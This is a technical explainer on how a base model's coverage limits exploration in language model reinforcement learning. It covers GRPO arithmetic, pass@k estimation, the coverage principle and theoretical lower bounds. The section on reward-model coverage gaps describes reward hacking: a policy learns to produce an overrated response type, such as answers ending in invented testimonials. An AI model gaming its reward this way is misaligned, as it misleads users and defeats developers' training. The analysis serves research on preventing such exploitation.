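# How a pretrained model's coverage limits exploration in language model reinforcement learning

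## What coverage means and why learning from samples depends on it

Coverage is the amount of probability that a language model puts on good responses to a prompt. Researchers use the term mostly in work on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the answers that scored well. Pretraining, the earlier and larger stage, uses text written mostly by people, whereas reinforcement learning uses text that the model generates itself. An answer that the model almost never produces therefore almost never receives a score, and training has little chance to make it more common.

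A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The base model, which papers also call the reference policy, is the policy from which reinforcement learning starts. Developers may have only pretrained it or may have already fine-tuned it on examples. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

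The score a response receives is called the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running tests on code, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. When no program can judge the response, a second model trained on human comparisons of responses assigns the reward.

### The objective and its solution

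Most methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the base model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy makes responses common that were rare under the base model. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of responses where the reward model is accurate, and it discourages collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

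The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

target(y given x) = base(y given x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(policy ‖ target). The first term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL term is zero, which happens when the policy equals the target.

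With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. If the base model gives one correct proof a thousand times as often as another, so does the target. But correct responses as a group can become common under the target even if they are rare under the base model. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and β is 0.1, each correct response gains a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, relative to incorrect ones, and the target solves the problem 96% of the time. If the base model solves it once in a million attempts, the target solves it about 2% of the time, and a smaller β would raise that figure.

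So the objective readily allows rare answers. But the formula requires the reward of every possible response, and a learner has rewards only for the responses it has sampled.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it again to train the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each prompt, the current policy generates a group of rollouts, and a checker scores each one. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then updates the model's parameters to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can change the policy.

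If one of eight rollouts is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so the update strongly reinforces the single success.

If all eight rollouts are wrong, the mean reward is 0, so every reward minus the mean is 0, and the standard deviation is 0 too. Dividing one by the other is undefined, so implementations need a convention. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) sets all advantages in such a group to zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, and only the KL penalty still acts, pulling the model back toward the base model. The eight failures do rule out eight responses, but the algorithm can't use that information because it learns from differences in reward within the group.

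*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives exactly how the GRPO update depends on the number of correct rollouts. When k of G rollouts are correct, the update points from the wrong rollouts toward the correct ones, with a multiplier of √(k(G − k)) / G. For groups of eight, the multiplier is 0 with no successes, 0.33 with one and 0.5 with four, so the first success raises it about twice as much as the next three combined. A group with no successes also produces no update under Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. DAPO, another variant, discards such groups and samples more.

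How often this happens depends on p, the policy's chance of success on the prompt. A group of G rollouts is unanimous, all wrong or all right, with probability (1 − p)^G + p^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no learning signal, including groups on problems that are too easy. When p = 0.001, unanimous groups are almost always all wrong. The chance that eight rollouts contain a success is 1 − 0.999^8, or 0.8%, about one group in 125.

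*DeepSeek-R1* reports the training settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that skipped fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the questions. The average question therefore received about 26 rollouts in the entire run. If each rollout has probability p = 0.001 of being correct, the chance of seeing at least one correct answer to such a question is 2.5%.

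This holds only if p stays at its initial value, but p can change during training. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so reinforcing a method on an easier problem can raise the chance of success on a harder one. Something like this clearly happens, since the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a test of competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Low coverage of one problem is therefore less of an obstacle when the training set contains related problems that the model sometimes solves.

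In a small experiment, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*) isolated the effect of a model's starting chance of producing a rewarded answer. They trained models to produce one exact film quotation and rewarded only the full string. They also fine-tuned copies of each model beforehand to make the quotation more or less likely. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows:

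| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Chance of the quotation before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation raised | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Quotation suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, began at 3.5%, made no progress for 40 steps, and then climbed to 99.9%. This does not establish a universal threshold, because in the same work Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% on a single competition problem (about five successes in 128 samples) and reached only 10.2%. Training a model away from a string may also damage more than that string, which weakens the evidence from the suppressed copies.

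The type of reward matters too. An outcome reward gives feedback only on the finished answer, while a process reward does so on each step. When Clay and colleagues switched to partial credit for correct intermediate steps, the model that had stalled at 10.2% reached 92.2%. They had built that credit by hand around a known solution, which a developer doesn't have for an unsolved problem. Still, the result indicates that the difficulty came from combining low coverage with an all-or-nothing reward.

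### A limit of budget

Nothing so far makes a rare answer impossible. The last operation in a language model, the softmax, turns raw scores into token probabilities, and it gives every token a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, draw the consequence: every finite response the generation rules permit has some positive probability, before training and after it. (Many developers sample with a cut-off that discards the least likely tokens, and then some responses really do become unavailable.)

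Positive probability is a very weak property, however. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, remark that even uniformly random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. Producing one particular 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take around 10^100 attempts. The probability of success therefore has to be judged against the number of samples someone can realistically draw.

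If each sample independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to exp(−pn). Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p samples.

| Success chance p | At least one success in 8 | In 64 | In 1,024 | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 29 |
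| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | nearly 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.7% | 29,956 |

A response, or a class of responses, is reachable at budget n if it is likely to appear at least once in n samples, which requires a probability not far below 1/n. If its probability is exactly 1/n, the chance of seeing it is about 63%. At a tenth of that probability, the chance is just under 10%, and at a hundredth, about 1%. There is no sharp cutoff, but for practical purposes a response is reachable if its probability is a hundred times 1/n and unreachable if it is a hundredth of 1/n.

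Researchers usually measure coverage with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. To estimate it, they draw k or more responses to each problem in a benchmark, count a problem as solved if any of k passes the check, and average over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@1,024 comes closer to measuring what the model can produce at all, although on mathematics problems with short answers some of those successes will be lucky guesses.

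Theorists use a related quantity called the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of the target policy's probability of a response to the base model's. A large coefficient means poor coverage. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) explain it informally as the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance. In the worked example above, where p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the target policy multiplies the probability of each correct response by about 957, which is close to the 1/p = 1,000 draws that a first success takes on average.

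The coefficient is a worst case, so a single prompt that the base model covers poorly can make it enormous. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a coverage profile, the share of the target's responses that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the base model. If that share is small, drawing on the order of N samples from the base model and keeping the best will do nearly as well as the target. The profile thus measures coverage for a given number of samples.

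### Sharpening and exploration

Sharpening is training that shifts probability toward responses the base model already gives, without adding new ones. It can turn a useless solver into a good one by raising its success rate from one in a thousand to 96 in a hundred. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the view that reinforcement learning for reasoning mainly sharpens as prominent, though researchers dispute how far the evidence supports it. Because the base model gives every response some probability, a response can only be "new" relative to a given sampling budget. For example, a solution with a probability of one in a billion is formally present in the base model, but in practice no one would see it until training raised that probability to, say, one in ten.

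GRPO as described here explores passively, meaning that it collects data by sampling from the current policy without favouring novelty, so any discovery happens by chance. Deliberate exploration collects data by a rule that favours novel or informative responses. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes deliberate exploration as "incentivizing the model to discover truly novel and diverse behavior" and compares one version, which uses the model's internal representations, with plain random sampling.

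The two approaches can differ widely in how many rewards they need, which matters when each reward requires an expert's judgement or a long computation. They differ less in how much generated text they need. Foster and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an algorithm that needs few rewards must still draw many samples when coverage is poor. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that with outcome rewards, the number of reward queries can also be exponential in the worst case.

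### Coverage gaps in a reward model

When the reward comes from a trained model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it also depends on which responses were sampled. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers sample pairs of responses from a fine-tuned model and ask people which they prefer. They then fit a reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first response equals 1 / (1 + exp(second reward − first reward)). If the first response's reward is one unit higher, that probability is about 73%.

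These comparisons determine the reward only for the kinds of response that were sampled. A reward-model coverage gap is a region of responses where the reward model had little or no training data, so its scores there are unreliable. Suppose that an odd type of answer, such as one that ends with an invented testimonial, makes up one in 10,000 of the base model's responses. A labelling round with 1,000 prompts and two responses to each has an 18% chance of containing even one example. Suppose also that the reward model overrates this type by one unit and scores everything else equally. With β = 0.1, the closed form multiplies its odds by 22,000, and the target policy produces it 69% of the time. Policy training draws far more samples than people can label (DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run used about 5.3 million rollouts), so it has many more chances to produce the types of response that the labellers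 never saw.

Good test scores for the reward model do not rule this out. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model with low error on its data distribution can still yield a policy that falls far short of the best achievable one, mainly because optimisation moves the policy away from that distribution. More labels on the starting policy's responses may not help either. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of those responses is generally no longer the best fit once the policy has moved. The argument assumes, realistically, that the reward model cannot match human preferences exactly. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, citing the policy's tendency to exploit them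 and the resources needed to retrain them.

The common remedy is to sample responses from the current policy, collect labels on them, refit the reward model and continue training. *DeepSeekMath* included such a loop and mixed in 10% of the older data at each round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this loop on a small scale, with a policy of 410 million parameters and a larger reward model in place of human judges. Exploitation of reward errors fell from round to round, and fell most when they kept the comparisons from every earlier round, but some remained after the fourth. For most methods, gains in true quality tapered off after the third round.

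The loop works as well as it does because it exposes overrated responses. When the reward model overrates a type of response, training makes that type common, and labellers see it in the next batch of samples. Underrated responses become rarer instead. If a good type of response started at one in 10,000 and the reward model underrates it by one unit, the target policy produces it about once in 220 million samples, so fresh sampling from that policy will almost never bring it up for correction. Other good responses are so rare under the base model that no reward model, accurate or not, has scored them. Anyone planning a new round of labels therefore has to work out which of these problems more sampling can fix.

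## How to measure what the base model can already produce

Developers can measure coverage before training by sampling the base model many times on each question and checking every answer. Some questions should come from the training set, because a small test set may contain none that the model can solve even when the training set contains a few. The prompt format, sampling settings and length limit should match those of the planned rollouts.

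These settings change the result. A higher temperature makes the model sample unlikely tokens more often. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The length limit matters because a response that is cut off counts as a failure. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, allowed one base model 31,744 tokens per answer but another only 3,072, the most it can handle.

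The results should include each question's success rate as well as the average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show three programming problems that OpenAI's Codex model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average, 36%, doesn't show that GRPO would learn almost nothing from the hardest problem. A group of eight rollouts on that problem would contain both right and wrong answers only 4% of the time, compared with 77% for the middle problem and 57% for the easiest.

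### The pass@k estimator

Suppose a developer draws n samples for a question and c of them are correct. The standard estimate of pass@k, for any k up to n, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets and 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

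Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. In this example, it gives 67%. If the true success rate is 20%, the true pass@5 is 67%. Over many repetitions with ten samples each, the substitution averages 59%, while the estimator above averages the true 67%.

Pass@k depends only on the probability of success, so it can't show how many different solutions a model can produce. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model with two methods, and both reached a pass@32 of about 97% on grade-school mathematics. Yet the share of distinct three-word sequences in the correct solutions was 15% lower for one method than for the other.

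### What zero successes prove

If none of n samples is correct, the success chance may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound u is the chance at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

A model that fails on all 1,024 samples could still have a success chance of up to about 0.3% per sample. Wu and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 0.037% for 8,192 samples with no successes. These bounds apply only to the prompt, sampling settings and checker used in the test.

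Whether a 0.3% success rate per rollout matters depends on the training budget. With 26 rollouts per question, roughly the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, a single question with that success rate has about a 7% chance of producing a correct answer. But 10,000 such questions would together produce over 700 correct rollouts. A developer who sees no correct answers on a few hard questions therefore can't conclude that training will never produce a reward.

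### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, however the model reached it. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve a problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K to exclude such successes. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The formula is the same, except that c counts only samples with both correct reasoning and a correct answer. If one of the two correct answers in the example above rests on faulty reasoning, the estimate falls from 78% to 50%.

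This is difficult because someone has to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had a language model with eight billion parameters check each solution several times. They reported results under three rules for accepting a solution: at least one check approves it, a majority approve it, or all approve it. They also reviewed some of the model's verdicts on very hard problems by hand, and they acknowledge that it accepts some flawed reasoning and rejects some sound reasoning.

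These errors matter more as K grows, since a single wrongly approved solution earns full credit. If 50 of 1,024 samples reach the right answer by luck and the judge approves 5% of flawed solutions, the chance that it approves at least one of the 50 is 92%. Requiring the judge to approve a solution on every reading helps if its mistakes vary between readings, but not if it misses the same flaw every time. *Primitives and Paths* recommends a check that takes less work, which is to inspect a random sample of the successes and report how many are false.

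CoT-Pass@K is a better measure of whether the model can solve a problem, but ordinary pass@k better predicts whether training will receive any reward, because an outcome reward also credits answers that are correct by luck.

### Formats, truncation and contamination

Other errors make a base model look weaker than it is. A purely pretrained model has learned to continue text, so it may not put its answer where the checker reads it. A few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) can show it the right format. Wu and colleagues ran into format problems on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. Their base model wrote palindromes with spaces between the letters and answered "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker accepted only the right-hand side. They clarified the instructions and made the checker less strict.

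Formatting failures can be common. Duan found 395 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rarely solved, and on 146 of them more than a quarter of its samples had no final answer in the required form. Training corrects this, which can look like an improvement in mathematical ability. Measuring the base model twice, once with the training prompt and once with few-shot examples, helps distinguish the two. If only the few-shot result is good, the model probably has a format problem, although the examples may also have taught it something about the task.

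Top-p sampling can also hide ability. At each step it keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia text, and found that this would discard the writer's token about 4% of the time at p = 0.95 and 8% at p = 0.9. Those figures don't translate directly into lost solutions, because mathematical reasoning may be more predictable than prose and a correct solution can usually be worded in many ways. But Wu and colleagues sampled at p = 0.95, so their zeros limit the chance of success only under that cut-off.

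Turning off top-p often does little harm to accuracy. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that, for models whose accuracy holds up as temperature rises, no truncation method beat plain sampling on two benchmarks at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. Other models may lose accuracy without truncation.

Contamination, by contrast, can inflate measured coverage, because a model that saw a benchmark's solutions during pretraining may recall them. Wen and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-32B solves problems from the older MATH-500 and AMC23 sets within a few attempts, and that without knowing its training data, nobody can tell whether the problems are easy for it or familiar. They put more weight on AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training cutoff. Duan likewise checked the main findings on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions.

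### Why the loss is a poor substitute

Sampling takes a lot of compute, but pretraining already produces a measurement, the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of real text, so it is low when the model assigns the text high probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues explain in *The Coverage Principle* why a lower loss need not mean better coverage.

They use the coverage profile with the source of the training data in place of the target policy, so it is the share of the source's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare:

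Cov_N = probability that source(y given x) / model(y given x) ≥ N, for y drawn from the source

A lower profile value means better coverage. The KL divergence between source and model is the average logarithm of the same ratio, and for whole responses it differs from the loss only by a constant. The loss therefore measures the average shortfall, while the profile measures how often the shortfall is too large for about N samples to overcome.

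A model can have a lower loss than another model but produce a good response on fewer prompts. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the source gives only good responses, and that on every prompt model A gives each of them 1/20 of its probability under the source. Model A's KL divergence is log 20, or about 3.0. Model B matches the source on 90% of prompts, but on the rest it makes each good response e^20 (about 485 million) times less likely than the source does. Its KL divergence is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, so model B has the lower loss. With 100 samples per prompt, however, model A produces a good response on 99.4% of prompts and model B on only 90%.

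Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL / (log N − 1), so a low KL divergence guarantees some coverage, but the guarantee is weak. With a KL divergence of 2, getting Cov_N down to 10% could take N = e^21, or about 1.3 billion samples. KL divergence also tends to grow with response length, which weakens the guarantee further. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did.

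Coverage can also improve faster than the loss as the training data grow. Suppose one in 1,000 of the source's responses is of an unusual type, and a simple model uses 500 examples to learn only how often that type occurs. The type has a 61% chance of never appearing in those examples. If it doesn't appear, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model still covers 99.9% of the source's responses.

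The paper's main theorem generalises this example. Next-token prediction selects the model that makes the training data most likely. Each training response that a model makes N times rarer than the source does lowers the model's log-likelihood by log N relative to the source, so a model that does this often can't be the best fit. The profile measures how many responses the model makes too rare, while the loss also depends on how rare it makes each one, so a few extreme cases can dominate the loss. The coverage principle is the claim that next-token prediction improves coverage as a by-product, at a rate that need not worsen with response length.

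The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters can match the source exactly, and it helps with a task only if the source contains good answers to that task. The proof also concerns the best-fitting model, and the same work shows that ordinary gradient descent on a simplified class of models can still give coverage that worsens with length. Developers usually can't calculate the profile because they don't know the source's probabilities, so pass@k remains the practical measurement.

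### Predicting the gains from training

Pass@k is useful for choosing which version of a model to train with reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, accuracy after the first stage explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out solutions predicted final accuracy much better, raising the explained share by up to 50 percentage points. The loss was informative because it revealed overfitting. Repeating the same examples many times raised accuracy at first but left less room for improvement later. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, also found that pretraining checkpoints with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

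Predicting which problems will improve is harder. Duan compared 18 trained versions of two base models on problems that the base model had solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of samples. Independent training runs largely improved on the same problems, so the gains were not random. Yet the base model's success rate correlated only weakly with the gains, at 0.19 for one base model and 0.29 for the other. Duan tried several predictors available before training, alone and in combination, and the best captured 30% and 24% of the predictable variation. Restricting the study to rarely solved problems probably weakened the correlation with success rate. Still, the gains of a single existing trained version predicted those of a new run better than any of these signals.

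*Primitives and Paths* proposes a second measurement for problems whose full solutions are rare. The developer breaks a correct solution into steps, gives the model everything it needs for each step, and measures how often it completes that step. The lowest of these rates is the problem's primitive coverage. If the model can do every step but rarely produces a full solution, it needs help combining steps. If it fails at the steps, it probably needs further teaching before reinforcement learning.

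The experiments used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem chained two to four operations. Three small models received different supervised training and then identical reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. Some of the results on 150 held-out problems were:

| Model and earlier training | F / G alone | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
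|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, F only | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F, then 300 combinations | 97% / 0% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G, then 100 combinations | 100% / 100% | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |

Pass@64 predicted the outcome for 17 of the 18 starting points across the three models. All nine with a pass@64 above zero improved, and eight of the nine at zero stayed there. Primitive coverage was less reliable. Qwen3-1.7B mastered both operations and still learned nothing. The version trained on G only inside combinations failed at G alone, but it used G in full solutions and improved. *Primitives and Paths* therefore does not claim that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what pass@k does.

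The exception was Gemma-3-1B, which rose from zero to 47.6%. According to its logs, before reinforcement learning it had solved six of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 samples, and a test of 150 problems with 64 samples each would record no successes 64% of the time.

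## What low coverage costs, in theory

If Gemma-3-1B's few early successes had been ten times rarer, there might have been none to reinforce. Theorists have studied how quickly the amount of training needed grows as good answers become rarer. Three of their results are lower bounds, which give the minimum amount of sampling or labelling a method needs on at least some problems.

### A better response that Online DPO never tries

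Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the closed form for the target policy, so that any policy implies a reward for each response:

implied reward(y) = β × log(policy(y) / base(y)) + a constant

Training adjusts the policy until the implied rewards fit people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model, where the constant cancels out. Online DPO repeats this in rounds, each time sampling two responses from the current policy, collecting a preference between them, and refitting the policy to all the comparisons collected so far.

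*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail with only two possible responses and no prompt. Response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 1/2. The base model produces A with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)) and otherwise produces B. The algorithm must choose between two policies: the base model and the best policy for the KL-penalised objective.

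If both samples in a round are B, the algorithm compares B with itself. Both policies fit that comparison equally well, so it gives the algorithm no evidence for moving away from the base model. The chance that every sample in the first T rounds is B is (1 − p)^(2T), which is about 37% when T = 1/(2p). So for up to ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, there is about a 37% chance that every policy so far falls at least 1/8 short of the best value of the objective.

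| β | Base model's chance of producing A | Rounds covered by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.00037% | about 134,000 |

With a smaller β, rarer responses are worth learning, but a given response is no harder to sample. In this example, a policy that always produces A has a KL penalty of β log(1/p), which is 1/8, and gains almost 1/2 in reward. At β = 0.01, a penalty of 1/8 corresponds to a response that the base model gives once in 268,000 samples. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a response that rare would be 0.625, which is more than the gain in reward, so the best policy would mostly produce B. Online DPO runs into trouble when β is small because the objective then favours rare responses that the sampling seldom finds.

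The result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. If it switched policies whenever both fit equally well, it would reach the best one by luck. But keeping the current policy is realistic, because comparing a response with itself gives a zero gradient, so a real run that starts at the base model wouldn't move. The theorem also requires β to be below about 0.087, while Xie and colleagues used 0.1 in their own language model experiments.

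Anyone who knew there were two responses could try both. Xie and colleagues' alternative, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), does something similar. It adds a term to the DPO objective that favours policies that give low probability to the base model's samples. After a round in which both samples are B, this term breaks the tie in favour of the policy that produces B less often, which is the best policy.

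More generally, the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible data distribution would cover the policies under consideration, even when the base model's coverage is poor. In the two-response problem, sampling A and B equally often covers both policies to within a factor of two. The practical evidence is more limited. Xie and colleagues report that XPO matched other DPO variants in a preliminary test while using less preference data. But on four additional reasoning benchmarks, three rounds of XPO scored 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than three rounds of ordinary DPO.

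### The cost of labels and the cost of samples

Online DPO needs a label for every pair it samples, so its labelling and sampling costs rise together. A learner could instead draw many responses and request labels for only a few. Suppose an expert charges $50 to label a response, a sample costs one cent, and one response in 10,000 is good. Labelling every sample until a good one appears costs about $500,000 on average. If a rule that costs almost nothing to run could narrow 10,000 samples to 20, including the good one, the search would cost about $1,100.

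Foster and colleagues count the learner's requests for rewards separately from its requests for sampled responses. In their framework, the learner can find out about the model only through a sampling oracle, which returns one response per request. In the stronger version, the learner chooses a prompt and a setting of the model's parameters. It receives a response sampled under that setting, along with the response's features, a list of d numbers that describes it. In the weaker version, the learner can sample only from the base model.

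The policies all have the form

policy(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(θ·φ(y) / β)

where φ(y) is the response's features, θ is the list of adjustable parameters, and θ·φ(y) is the sum of their products. This is called a linear softmax policy. It has the same form as the target policy, except that a weighted sum of features replaces the reward.

Suppose that there are M possible responses and that the coverage coefficient is at most C. Foster and colleagues prove that any learner that reliably gets within 1/4 of the best value on every such problem must do one of two things. It must request at least M/8 labels, or it must draw a number of samples of at least the order of

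min(C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2))

This holds even with the stronger oracle. The second term comes from the KL penalty, which limits how rare a response the target policy can favour. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient can't exceed exp(1/β).

The proof uses a problem with one prompt and one hidden response, which is the only response that earns a reward. The base model produces it with probability p and otherwise always gives the same other response. The hidden response's feature vector is a randomly chosen direction θ*, and every other response's feature vector is zero.

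A learner can look for the hidden response in three ways. It can request labels for responses it chooses, but each has about a 1/M chance of being right. It can sample from the base model, which succeeds with probability p. Or it can choose a new θ, which multiplies the odds of the hidden response by exp(θ·θ*/β). This helps greatly if θ points in nearly the same direction as θ*, but when d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The chance that θ·θ* exceeds β is at most exp(−β²d/2), and otherwise the odds rise by at most a factor of e.

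Until the learner finds the hidden response, it sees only the worthless response and rewards of zero, which give no hint about where to look next. The total chance of finding it is therefore at most about

(p + exp(−β²d/2)) × samples + labels / M

up to a constant factor on the first term. If this total is small, the final policy is little better than a random guess. Even for short answers, M is so large that guessing is hopeless. If d is large as well, the learner has to draw on the order of 1/p samples.

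Poor coverage does not necessarily increase the number of labels needed, though. Suppose the learner already had the complete list of responses and their features. Only one response has nonzero features, so a single label would confirm that it is the good one. More generally, when the reward is a weighted sum of d features, labels on a varied set of responses determine the weights, and the learner can then calculate the rewards of responses it has never sampled.

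According to Foster and colleagues, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² labels to get within ε of the best value, regardless of coverage. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is a million labels before constants and logarithms, which is small only compared with an exponential number. XPO samples just two responses per round, but each round also requires finding the best policy under an objective that includes the exploration term, and Foster and colleagues know of no efficient way to do that. Their theorem implies that, on the hidden-response problem, this step must itself require many samples, so XPO does not contradict the lower bound. SpannerSampling, an algorithm from the same work, also keeps the number of labels independent of coverage, but it needs more samples when coverage is poor.

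How much this separation saves depends on the source of the reward. In RLVR, checking a response with a program often takes less compute than generating one, so reducing the number of labels saves little. When the judge is a human expert or a slow proof checker, the savings can be large, provided the features show which responses are worth judging.

The theorem is limited because the term exp(β²d/2) can be much smaller than the coverage coefficient. With d = 4,000 features and β = 0.05, the term is only 148. Foster and colleagues therefore focus on cases where d is at least 1/β³, which is 8,000 at β = 0.05 and a million at β = 0.01.

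The framework also withholds the model's log-probabilities, which developers can normally read. In the hidden-response problem, exact log-probabilities would be enough to find the hidden response. The probability of the worthless response under a given θ depends on θ·θ*, so reading it for d suitable settings of θ would reveal θ*. Sampling with θ = θ* would then produce the hidden response almost every time. Foster and colleagues left out log-probabilities to simplify the proof, and they expect a similar bound to be harder to prove when log-probabilities are available. Finding a good response this way would be harder in a real model, because its remaining probability is spread over a vast number of good and bad responses.

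### Policy gradient and the likelihood quantile

GRPO is a policy gradient method, a type of method that raises the probability of responses in proportion to how well they score. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* analyses a simple method of this type. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, made up of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V, so there are V^L possible responses. The outcome reward is 1 if every token is correct and 0 otherwise. As in the work by Foster and colleagues, the features are fixed and training changes only the weights on them. The analysis also assumes that some setting of the weights scores each correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ, as long as the earlier tokens are correct.

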